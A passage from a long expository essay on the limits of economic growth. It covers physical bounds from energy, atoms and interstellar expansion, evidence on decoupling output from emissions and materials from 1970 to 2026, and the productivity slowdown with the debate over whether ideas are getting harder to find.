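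The economist in the dialogue also imagines people enjoying virtual mansions that need very little energy. The physicist objects that a supercomputer at his university draws 5 megawatts, 50,000 times as much as a human body, and that some people would always prefer real flowers and real rain. Computers may become much more efficient, which could weaken the first objection. The second fails even if half of humanity rejects virtual goods. If that half stays at today's living standard while the other half's rises by 2 percent a year, average growth starts at 1 percent and climbs towards 2 percent.

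In an epilogue to the dialogue, Murphy grants that life could keep improving on a fixed supply of energy, perhaps for thousands of years, and that this is a form of economic growth. He doubts that it could continue at 2 percent a year. Noah Smith thinks Murphy has conceded the whole argument, since economists already count such improvements as growth. Murphy does concede that energy limits alone do not end growth. How fast life can improve without more energy is a question about value, which the calculations about atoms address directly.

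### More than one world economy per atom

Hanson had made a more general argument in September 2009, in a blog post called *Limits To Growth*. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years. If that continued for 10,000 years, output would grow by a factor of 10^200. There are about 10^70 atoms within a million light-years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

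In Karnofsky's later version, 8,200 years of 2 percent growth leads to more than one present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy. His assumptions favour growth. He takes a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, and lets people use every atom, even though light could cross only a small part of the galaxy in that time. As with waste heat, the growth rate matters far more than the size of the limit. If people could reach only one atom in 10,000, the economy would hit the limit about 470 years sooner. At 1 percent growth, it would take about 16,000 years.

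Hanson's post responded to the economist Bryan Caplan, who objected that economics is about value rather than matter. Caplan argued that if people accept virtual goods in place of real ones, everyone could rule a simulated utopia despite a shortage of atoms.

Hanson answered by asking what risks people would take for such a life. Imagine someone living at subsistence level, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. This person could accept today's average income, 20 times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times subsistence if all of them show a 1. If the prize were worth that much, they should choose the dice. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough for a human being to take this gamble. Caplan replied that a person who was a god in a virtual universe might be infinitely better off than anyone today. Hanson asked whether that person would have given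 up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of that life.

Karnofsky also grants that one extraordinary experience could in principle be worth more than today's world output multiplied by the number of atoms in the galaxy. He calculates that someone who valued it that highly would have to accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. He then imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, a world economy growing at 2 percent a year would still reach their combined value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better.

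The gambles are less decisive than they seem, because they depend on how satisfaction rises with income. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, rising from subsistence to 10^140 times that income adds only about 108 times as much satisfaction as rising from subsistence to today's average. Hanson's subject would then want odds better than 1 in 108, and refusing the gamble would not show whether such an income is possible. The economy could grow enormously while people's lives improved steadily and noticeably.

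Neither version therefore proves that measured GDP could not grow so much, but anyone who expects it to has the difficult task of explaining what people would be buying. Hanson doubts it because better designs become harder to find. If imagination improved by 4 percent a year, a virtual world designed 529 years from now would be a billion times better than today's. He thinks a civilisation that had already been searching for the best designs for a million years would find only small improvements. His argument applies the diminishing returns to research from the growth theories of the 1990s to enjoyment, and it is a judgment about human tastes rather than a law of physics.

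The limited supply of atoms hardly matters over the next thousand years. Growth of 2 percent a year would multiply output about 400 million times in that period, and the solar system alone contains about 10^57 atoms.

### Trying to put a ceiling on value

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to replace these intuitions with physical bounds. They start with economic value. Growth of 2 percent a year for 100,000 years, about the time it would take to settle the whole galaxy, would multiply output by 10^860. They compare this with what the galaxy's 3 × 10^42 kilograms of matter might be worth:

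| What the galaxy's matter becomes | Average annual growth it allows over 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at about $5 a milligram | 0.075% |
| People, each producing $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People, each producing today's world output every year | 0.1% |
| People, each producing 10^100 dollars a year | 0.3% |

If settling the galaxy took only 60,000 years, the last figure would rise to about half a percent.

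These low averages are consistent with an economy that grows quickly for millennia and then almost stops. At 2 percent a year, the economy would take about 3,800 years to reach the total in the first row and about 15,000 years to reach the total in the last. The ceilings also come from assumed prices and incomes. No physical law prevents a person from producing more than 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year, so someone who thinks value has nothing to do with matter can reject the whole table.

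Sandberg and Manheim address that position in their other argument. Whatever people value, they must be able to prefer one state of the world to another, which takes a physical brain or machine. The part of the universe they can affect holds a finite amount of information, so it has a finite number of distinguishable states. The best of these is a finite number of steps better than the worst. If people also say how much better one state is than another, something physical has to represent the number. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the Milky Way could store at most 10^134 bits.

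This is a good argument that value cannot be infinite, provided current physics is right and value has to affect somebody's choices. But it is almost useless as a limit on growth, because no economy would ever reach it. The largest number the galaxy could store has about 3 × 10^133 digits, while 100,000 years of growth at 2 percent produces a number with 861 digits. A ranking of 2^(10^134) states also allows every year to be better than the last for longer than stars will exist. The paper also gives much lower limits, but they rest on guesses about how much people can be worth to each other.

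### What settling space would change

Moving power stations and heavy industry off the Earth would remove the waste-heat limit, since equipment spread through space can radiate from a much larger area. Energy use could then grow until it matched the Sun's output, about 20 trillion times today's level. At 2.3 percent a year, growth could continue for about 900 years beyond the 400 that Murphy allows on Earth, after which it would require energy from other stars.

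Settlers who spread beyond the solar system in all directions at a constant speed would reach a volume that grows with the cube of time rather than exponentially. If output were proportional to that volume, it would grow by about 3 percent a year after a century of expansion, 0.3 percent after a thousand years and 0.03 percent after ten thousand. Faster ships would make the economy larger at every date but would not change these growth rates. The rates would fall further once the settlers reached the top and bottom of the galaxy's disc, which is about 1,000 light-years thick, because the number of stars within reach would then grow only with the square of time.

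To keep the percentage constant, the frontier would have to move ever faster. The engineer Colin McInnes calculated in 2002 where this becomes impossible, as Wiley (2011) explains in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. For the volume to grow by 1 percent a year, the radius must grow by a third of a percent. At a radius of 300 light-years, that is one light-year per year, which is the speed of light. An expansion that began with a sphere the size of the Earth would reach this limit, the "light cage", after about 8,000 years. If the frontier can move at only one-twentieth of the speed of light, which Wiley considers more realistic, the cage has a radius of 15 light-years and contains 52 stars.

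McInnes arrives at 8,000 years by treating empty space as if it were as useful as the Earth. Counting starlight instead gives a much earlier date. Using Wiley's figure of about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year in the Sun's neighbourhood, energy growth of 2.3 percent a year would require expansion faster than light once people had spread about 130 light-years from the Sun. This would happen roughly 1,800 years from now, when people would be using the entire output of some 37,000 stars like the Sun.

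McInnes thought that a civilisation would collapse if it reached the cage while still growing exponentially. Wiley doubts this, because so few people could travel between stars that an overcrowded system could not spread its problems to neighbouring systems. Either way, new territory does not make people richer if the population grows as fast as the matter and energy within reach.

Sandberg and Manheim conclude from the cube law that long-run economic growth can be at most polynomial, meaning that output rises no faster than some fixed power of time. This is true of matter and energy, but for value it also requires a limit on how much a given amount of matter can be worth. The only such limit they derive from physics is set by information, and it is enormous. Polynomial growth, like additive growth, could continue without end if there were always more space to reach, but the standard model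 of cosmology implies that the reachable space is limited. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away is already out of reach, even at the speed of light. The stock of matter that people could ever use is therefore finite, and once they had reached all of it, further growth would have to come from finding better uses for it.

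## Output and resource use, 1970 to 2026

The limits that physicists derive from waste heat and the supply of atoms are at least centuries away. How much output people can get from each unit of energy and material matters much sooner, and there are relevant measurements from the past half century.

### Growth minus the fall in intensity

Resource use equals GDP multiplied by intensity, the amount of the resource used per unit of GDP. Resource use therefore grows at roughly the GDP growth rate minus the rate at which intensity falls. If GDP grows by 3 percent a year and energy intensity falls by 1 percent a year, energy use grows by about 2 percent a year. After a century at these rates, GDP would be about 19 times as large and energy use about 7 times as large.

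This is relative decoupling, in which output grows faster than resource use. Absolute decoupling, in which resource use falls while output grows, requires resource use per unit of GDP to fall faster than GDP rises.

The world economy since 1970 has stayed close to the example. The rounded figures below come from the World Bank for GDP, the United Nations for materials, the Energy Institute for energy and the Global Carbon Project for carbon dioxide.

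| | 1970 | Latest | Increase | Growth per year | Yearly fall in intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | – | – | 5-fold | 3.0% | – |
| Materials extracted (billion tonnes) | 30 | 107 | 3.6-fold | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Primary energy (exajoules) | 205 | 620 | 3-fold | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Fossil carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) | 15 | 38 | 2.5-fold | 1.7% | 1.3% |

If today's economy emitted as much carbon dioxide per unit of output as it did in 1970, it would emit about 75 billion tonnes a year, twice the actual amount. But the totals rose in every row of the table.

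The International Energy Agency reports that energy intensity fell somewhat faster, by about 2 percent a year in the 2010s and 1.3 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. It adjusts GDP for differences in price levels between countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as China and India. At the 2023 UN climate conference, governments agreed to aim for a decline of 4 percent a year by 2030. If GDP grew by 3 percent a year, the world's energy use would then fall by about 1 percent a year.

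### Why energy has been hard to decouple

Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) conducted the largest review of this evidence, *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*. They screened more than 8,000 studies published between 1972 and mid-2019 and kept 835. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases. Long-term absolute decoupling was rare, although some industrialised countries had recently cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew.

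Useful exergy, a measure of the energy that ends up moving, heating or lighting things, has tended to grow about as fast as GDP. Countries reduced their use of primary energy (coal, oil and other sources as they enter the economy) per unit of GDP largely by wasting less of it in engines, boilers and power stations.

Gains in conversion efficiency have a limit. If a fifth of the available energy now does useful work, perfect conversion could reduce primary energy per unit of GDP to a fifth of its present level, which would take about 160 years at 1 percent a year. After that, energy use could grow more slowly than GDP only if each unit of output required less useful energy. The studies are weak evidence about whether a richer economy could reduce that requirement, because they cover a period in which much of the world was building its first roads, factories and power grids.

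Greater efficiency also increases demand for energy services. Jevons wrote in 1865 that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect the economical use of coal to reduce consumption. A more efficient car makes each kilometre cheaper, so its owner drives further. Economists call the part of the expected saving lost this way the rebound effect.

If fuel is the only cost of driving, and people drive ε percent more when the cost per kilometre falls by 1 percent, then fuel use is proportional to

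efficiency^(ε − 1)

Doubling fuel efficiency would halve fuel use if people drove the same distance. If the elasticity of distance driven with respect to efficiency (ε) is 0.3, fuel use falls by 38 percent. It does not change if ε is 1, and it rises by 41 percent if ε is 1.5. Jevons similarly expected greater efficiency to increase coal use.

Drivers may also spend the money they save on something else that uses energy, such as a flight, and cheaper transport can make the whole economy grow. In a 2021 review, Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded that these effects together may cancel more than half of the energy savings from better efficiency. That estimate is uncertain because it relies heavily on economic models.

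Measured energy intensity already includes the rebound, since the extra driving appears in the figures for both fuel and output. Forecasts that extend the past trend therefore do not need to subtract it again. Forecasts that add up the savings engineers promise do need to subtract it. The rebound is no reason to expect growth to stop, because it consists of people getting more out of their energy, but it means that governments cannot rely on efficiency alone to cut energy use. A fuel tax or a limit on total emissions can prevent much of the rebound.

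### Carbon emissions since 2016

Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing land, grew by 0.3 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 1.7 percent in the previous decade, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). With GDP growing at about 3 percent, emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.6 percent a year.

Part of this slowdown came from land use rather than energy. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that land-use emissions averaged 21 percent less than in the decade before. Fossil emissions still grew by 0.8 percent a year between 2019 and 2025.

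For 2026, the Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 percent, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with a margin of error from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise. Carbon Brief attributes the decline largely to a 1.9 percent drop in oil emissions after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz. Coal emissions rose slightly, and fires and forest damage in south-east Asia pushed total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

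Earlier crises reduced emissions more, but only temporarily. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), fossil emissions fell by 3.3 percent when the Soviet Union broke up, 1.5 percent in the financial crisis and 5.7 percent in the pandemic, but recovered each time and generally reached new highs. In individual countries, though, emissions can peak during a crisis and not return to that level. Lilliestam (2023), in *Most industrialised countries have peaked carbon dioxide emissions during economic crises*, attributes these peaks to structural changes that the crises strengthened.

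The growth of clean technology is better evidence of a lasting change than one year's dip. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré and her colleagues estimate that solar and wind power avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. According to the Chinese news site 央广网 (2026), they project that rising demand will add 2.59 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2028. Solar, wind and electric vehicles would offset 64 percent of that increase on current trends and about 80 percent if countries adopt them faster, so emissions would still rise in both cases.

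In *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. Such estimates depend on what researchers assume emissions would otherwise have been. The paper also reports that the power sector's emissions fell by 0.9 percent that year, which is easier to check.

### Emissions at home and emissions in imports

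A country can cut its own emissions by closing a steel mill and importing the steel. Territorial accounts, which most national targets use, cover only emissions within a country's borders. Consumption-based accounts, which measure a country's carbon footprint, subtract the emissions from making its exports and add those from making its imports.

In 2023, greenhouse gas emissions from producing goods and services in France equaled 72 percent of the country's carbon footprint, according to Parrique's *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*. If a French mill that emits 10 units closes and a foreign mill emits 12 units to make the same steel for French buyers, France's territorial emissions fall by 10, but its footprint and the world's emissions both rise by 2.

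Haberl and colleagues warn that the gap between the two accounts does not measure how much industry has moved abroad. France, for example, generates most of its electricity from nuclear and renewable sources. If it exchanged goods with a country that generates electricity from coal, producing its imports would emit more carbon than producing its exports, even if no factory had ever moved.

Which countries appear to have decoupled growth from emissions depends on the accounting method. The Global Carbon Project counts 40 economies that significantly reduced their territorial fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 economies produce 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions. For 2019 to 2025 the count is 59, but some of those declines are too small to distinguish from chance.

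Parrique, an economist who rejects green growth, had detailed trade data for 35 of these 59 countries. In nine of them, including Belgium, Austria and South Korea, the footprint rose between 2019 and 2024 while domestic emissions fell. He reports no such pattern in the other 26, so shifting emissions abroad explains some of the apparent success but probably not most of it. His figures cover all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide, and those for 2024 are provisional.

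Other accounting choices also affect which countries appear to have decoupled. *Accounting matters* (Tilsted, 2021) shows that Denmark's claim to green growth depends on the method used, and standard footprint data omit international shipping, a major Danish industry. Revisions to GDP can also move a country on or off the list. Some counts use a looser definition of decoupling. Aldred, as quoted in Parrique's *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, cites a British think tank's finding that countries with 92 percent of the world economy have decoupled their footprints from growth. A share that large must include China, whose emissions were still growing by about 2.5 percent a year over the decade to 2024, so the think tank must be counting relative decoupling.

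### How fast emissions have fallen

In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) applied a stricter test to 36 high-income countries. To pass, a country needed continuous GDP growth and a sustained fall in its carbon footprint from 2013 to 2019, a period they chose to avoid the financial crisis and the pandemic. Eleven countries passed, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and they cut their emissions by an average of 1.6 percent a year.

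Four of the eleven (Australia, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg) are among the nine countries whose footprints Parrique found rising after 2019. The two studies use different data and gases, but the overlap is a reason not to assume that seven years of progress will last.

Vogel and Hickel then divided the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before warming passes a given level, equally among the world's people. For an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the eleven countries would have had to cut their emissions by 30 percent a year by 2025. At the rates they had achieved, they would take 223 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent.

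The result depends heavily on the target and on the equal division. A simpler calculation for the whole world shows how much the target matters. If emissions fall by a constant percentage each year, their total from now on equals this year's emissions divided by that percentage. With emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes and the budgets in the 2026 edition of the Global Carbon Budget, the necessary rates are:

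| Warming limit (even chance) | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Yearly fall in emissions | Yearly fall in intensity with 3% GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 29% | 31% |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 8.5% | 11% |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 4.2% | 7% |

The 1.5°C target cannot be met at any plausible rate of growth unless people later remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. To meet the 2°C target, emissions intensity would have to fall by 7 percent a year with growth, almost three times as fast as in the past decade, or by 4.2 percent a year without growth.

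From 2013 to 2019, Britain's emissions per unit of GDP fell by 5.3 percent a year while GDP grew by about 2 percent, so emissions fell by 3.1 percent. With no growth and the same fall in intensity, emissions would have fallen by 5.3 percent a year. That is considerably faster, but still only a third of the 16 percent that Vogel and Hickel say Britain needed by 2025.

Post-growth advocates reject this way of estimating what their policy could achieve. They argue that the policy would cut private jets and large cars before hospitals, so emissions per unit of GDP would fall faster than before. That is plausible, but it means the case for the policy depends mainly on changing what people produce, with lower GDP as a possible side effect.

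### Materials and ecosystems

Economists who are optimistic about growth see the fall in carbon emissions as proof that technology can remove a constraint on growth. For two centuries, almost every increase in output meant burning more fossil fuel. Dozens of countries have now increased output without doing so, largely by using technologies that were still expensive in 2000. Le Quéré thinks faster deployment could "turn the tide on global emissions within a few years".

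Jason Hickel and the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis reply that it is easier to cut carbon emissions than material use while the economy grows. In their 2019 paper *Is Green Growth Possible?*, they found no evidence that the world could reduce its total material use while its economy grew. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues found in 2015 that a country's material footprint, which includes materials extracted abroad to make its imports, rises by about 6 percent on average for every 10 percent rise in GDP.

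The two sides partly measure different kinds of change. Replacing coal power with solar power eliminates most of the carbon dioxide emissions, but it uses a different mix of materials, and their total weight may be higher or lower. Substitution can end dependence on any one material without reducing total tonnage, because the substitute's weight also counts toward the total.

Total tonnage is a poor measure of either scarcity or harm. It counts a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of mercury, and about half of the total is sand, gravel and other construction minerals. Gravel is unlikely to run out, so rising tonnage is stronger evidence of growing pressure on land and wildlife than of an approaching limit to output.

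Recycling has so far done little to reduce this pressure. It supplies about 24 percent of metals in the European Union but only 12 percent of materials overall, according to Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025) in *The Physics of Sustainability*. They point out that a modern steel alloy can contain up to 20 elements, many in tiny amounts that are hard to recover.

Even perfect recycling cannot meet an economy's demand for materials while that demand keeps growing. Suppose demand grows by 2.4 percent a year and products last 30 years. Products discarded today contain only as much material as manufacturers used 30 years ago, which is about half of what they need now. Mines have to supply the rest. Even if demand stopped growing, mines would still have to replace any material that was lost.

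The broadest measure of environmental pressure is the set of nine planetary boundaries that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. Each is an estimate of how far people can alter one part of the Earth's environment, such as the climate, fresh water or the nitrogen cycle, before they risk destabilising the conditions in which civilisation developed. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research concluded in 2025 that the world had crossed seven of them.

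The ozone layer is one of the two exceptions. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, manufacturers found substitutes to use in refrigerators and spray cans, and the layer is slowly recovering while the economy grows. The phase-out covered a small group of chemicals with good replacements. Farmland and rainforest have no comparable replacement, although higher yields can reduce the area farmers need.

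The world economy has kept growing after crossing most of the planetary boundaries, so they are not ceilings on GDP. Scientists set them cautiously because they do not know exactly where serious damage begins. Crossing them might eventually reduce output, as pollution does in World3, but the boundaries give no estimate of when or by how much.

### Whether growth should continue

Much of the argument about decoupling concerns whether rich countries should pursue growth, not whether technology can sustain it. Vogel and Hickel judged eleven countries to have failed because they emit more than their fair share and so harm other people, but GDP rose every year in all eleven. Unless the damage from those emissions reduces output faster than innovation raises it, their findings are not evidence that growth must end.

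Vogel and Hickel want high-income countries to stop treating growth as a goal. They would scale down production they consider less necessary, such as sports utility vehicles, fast fashion and cruises, and expand public transport and home insulation. Shorter working hours, a public job guarantee and a minimum income would protect people whose industries shrank. Poorer countries would continue to increase production until everyone had a decent standard of living. Halloy and colleagues go further and argue for shrinking energy and material use to a steady state that could last for millennia.

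Naudé (2023) thinks, in *Melancholy Hues*, that neither green growth nor degrowth will stop the damage. He objects that degrowth is an expensive way to reduce emissions, would amount to austerity for the working class and could never win political support. Proposed income guarantees are meant to answer the second objection, but no rich country has deliberately tried such a programme, so its costs are largely unknown. Its supporters would also have to show how governments could pay for pensions and public services from a tax base that might shrink.

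Some researchers take a position between these two, which Jeroen van den Bergh and Kallis call "a-growth". A government that adopted it would set strict limits on emissions and resource use and be indifferent to GDP. The economy would grow within those limits only if technology improved quickly enough.

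## Slower growth, costlier research and fewer people, 1973 to 2026

Physical limits to growth are centuries away, but growth could fade much sooner if innovation yields less or if there are fewer people to innovate. Productivity growth fell in almost every rich country in the early 1970s. Apart from about a decade in the United States, it stayed low until 2019.

### The slowdown

The table gives average annual percentage growth in output per hour worked. The figures to 2006 come from a 2008 comparison by the economists Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer. The last row uses rounded OECD figures, with the euro area in place of western Europe.

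| Period | United States | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2007–2019 | about 1 | just under 1 |

Much of the slowdown in Europe happened because European firms had caught up with American ones. After the war, they could copy American methods, and by 1995 they produced nearly as much per hour. The American figures are better evidence about technology, because the United States had nobody to copy. Output per hour doubles in 28 years when it grows at 2.5 percent a year, and in 58 years at 1.2 percent.

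The revival after 1995 came from making computers and then from using them, especially in retail and wholesale trade. It faded around 2005, before the financial crisis, so the crisis can't have started the second slowdown. If growth is additive, as Philippon argues, some decline in the percentage rate is normal, but a smooth decline would not produce the sudden drop in 1973 and the strong recovery two decades later.

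Unmeasured gains from smartphones and free online services appear too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that if productivity had kept growing as fast as in the previous decade, American output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. Most estimates of what people gain from the new digital products are far smaller. Official figures do understate growth, but they also did so before 2004, so the error could explain a slowdown only if it had increased.

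### Gordon's case that the great inventions could happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks fast growth was the exception. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 transformed daily life in ways that nobody can repeat. In the mid-1880s, a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying some 36 tons of water. By 1940, 94 percent of American urban homes had piped water and almost all had electricity. Later inventors can improve plumbing, but they can't save those households the work of carrying water a second time.

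Gordon finds the same pattern elsewhere. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, but airliners have flown no faster since 1958. Central heating and air conditioning made homes comfortable all year. Women moved from housework into paid jobs, and families moved from farms to cities. In an earlier paper, he asked readers whether they would give up every invention since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets, and he expected them to give up the inventions.

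His estimates of US TFP growth fit this story:

| Period | TFP growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4 |

Gordon thinks innovation continues but now mainly affects entertainment, communication and information processing, while the earlier inventions changed almost everything people did. He also describes "headwinds" that would hold down incomes regardless of innovation, including an ageing population, stalled progress in education, rising inequality and public debt. For 2015 to 2040, he forecast growth of 1.2 percent a year in output per hour, 0.8 percent in output per person and only 0.3 percent in the median person's disposable income.

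Tyler Cowen had made a related argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). As Wladawsky-Berger (2018) summarises it, Americans had enjoyed two centuries of easy gains from abundant land, immigrant labour, wider access to education and the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, but had nearly exhausted them.

Growth need not slow after a gain that can happen only once, because other inventions can follow. Steam engines could replace muscle only once, for example, and electricity came next. Gordon must also claim that recent inventions matter less than the old ones, and his main evidence for this is slow productivity growth, which is what he set out to explain.

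Joel Mokyr, the historian who traces modern growth to the growth of knowledge, replied that if inventors have picked the low-hanging fruit, science lets them build taller ladders. He stresses that technology also improves science. The telescope and the microscope made new discoveries possible in the seventeenth century, as computers, lasers and gene-sequencing machines do now. New technologies also cause problems, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria, that give researchers more to solve. Mokyr's argument is a good reason not to predict the next fifty years of growth from the last fifty, but it does not explain why better tools had produced so little measured growth by 2019.

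Erik Brynjolfsson, who debated Gordon in 2013, offers an explanation for that. Major technologies raise productivity late because firms have to reorganise around them. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their buildings so that each machine had its own motor. While they reorganise, firms spend heavily on training, software and new procedures, which statisticians mostly do not count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later.

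In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson estimated this effect for computers. With the missing investment included, US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures. But firms had been making such investments since long before 2004, so the correction raises estimated growth both before and after the slowdown began. The delay could also be a reason to expect faster growth in the future, though a theory that allows delays of thirty or forty years is hard to test in less time than that.

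### Measuring the productivity of research

Gordon and his critics argued mostly from examples. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure how much progress each researcher achieves. One of them is Charles Jones, whose semi-endogenous theory predicts a decline. They define

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

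The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. A company that spends $100 million on research when such workers earn $100,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If 1,000 researchers once improved a technology by 2 percent a year and it now takes 2,000 to do so, research productivity has halved, whereas in Romer's theory it stays constant.

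The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth, about 35 percent a year, held steady for almost half a century. Semiconductor firms and their suppliers kept adding researchers over that period, and by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

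Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for crops, medicine, companies and the whole US economy. These are some of the results in their 2017 draft:

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
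| New types of drug | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% or −10.1% | 11 or 7 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | 19 or 10 |
| Listed companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

Crops have two figures because research on yields can be counted as plant breeding alone or as breeding plus work on protecting plants from pests and weeds. For diseases, the output is years of life saved, and research is measured by the number of scientific publications in one figure and the number of clinical trials in the other. Research on cotton, however, became more productive on the broader measure, and cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before its productivity declined.

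The company results are weaker evidence. Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded firms and measured ideas by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Among the 469 firms whose sales they could follow across three decades, research rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell to about a ninth. But companies often join the stock market while they are growing fast, and their percentage growth usually slows as they get bigger, even if their research is as productive as ever.

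New fields of invention, such as electricity and then semiconductors, have not fully made up for diminishing returns in research on individual products. If they had, the economy as a whole would need no more researchers than before to keep growing at the same rate. Research effort in the United States has instead risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by a little less than half, so research productivity is down to about one forty-first of its earlier level. The theories of Young, Peretto and Howitt require constant research productivity within each product, but it fell in nearly all the products that Bloom and colleagues examined.

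A fast decline in research productivity need not mean that a field is nearly exhausted. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent, so each 1 percent improvement made the next only about 0.2 percent harder. In the whole economy, each 1 percent improvement in technology made the next more than 3 percent harder. Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases. Their research productivity fell quickly because firms improved them so much, since better chips were useful almost everywhere.

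### What counts as one idea

These results depend on defining an idea as a fixed percentage improvement in technology. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold. They also object that Bloom and colleagues measure chips and crops in percentages but medicine in years of life, yet describe all three as evidence of the same decline. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions why percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark.

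Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title, and that is the relevant question for the future of exponential growth. Outside the chip industry, it also matters less whether research productivity is measured by percentage growth or absolute gains. American crop yields have risen by roughly the same amount each year, while research on them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, according to Asterisk, so the absolute gain per researcher fell too. It also fell in the economy as a whole. If TFP has roughly tripled since the 1930s and its percentage growth has almost halved, the absolute yearly gain is about 1.7 times as large. With 23 times as much research, the absolute gain per researcher has fallen about 14-fold, compared with 41-fold when measured by percentage growth.

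Guzey and colleagues have a better objection, which is that TFP is a terrible measure of innovation. TFP also reflects regulation, competition and how well an economy uses its workers. If any of these got worse, research productivity would appear to fall even if scientists were as inventive as ever.

Direct evidence about researchers is mixed. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams, as one would expect if they had more to learn before contributing. A 2023 analysis of citations by Michael Park and colleagues found that scientific papers had become less disruptive, but *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes two critiques. One of them, by Alexander Petersen and colleagues, attributes much of the decline to the growing number of papers available to cite. Despite the dispute, Clancy,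 in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, sees considerable agreement that in the data, a constant research effort does not keep producing constant percentage gains.

### More patents without more growth

To find out where the process breaks down, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they matched US patents to census records of private American employers from 1977 to 2021 to see whether spending on research and development (R&D) still leads to patents, and whether patents are still associated with growth.

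Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, also rose per dollar overall, with a surge and a slump in between. A firm that raised its R&D by 10 percent could expect about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and almost 5 percent more by the 2010s. Earlier studies had found declines partly because they concentrated on manufacturers and listed companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s.

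Patents also remained linked to growth. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster from 1977 to 1982 and 3.7 points faster from 2012 to 2017. But the growth that patenting firms shared, apart from what their own patents contributed, declined after the early 1990s.

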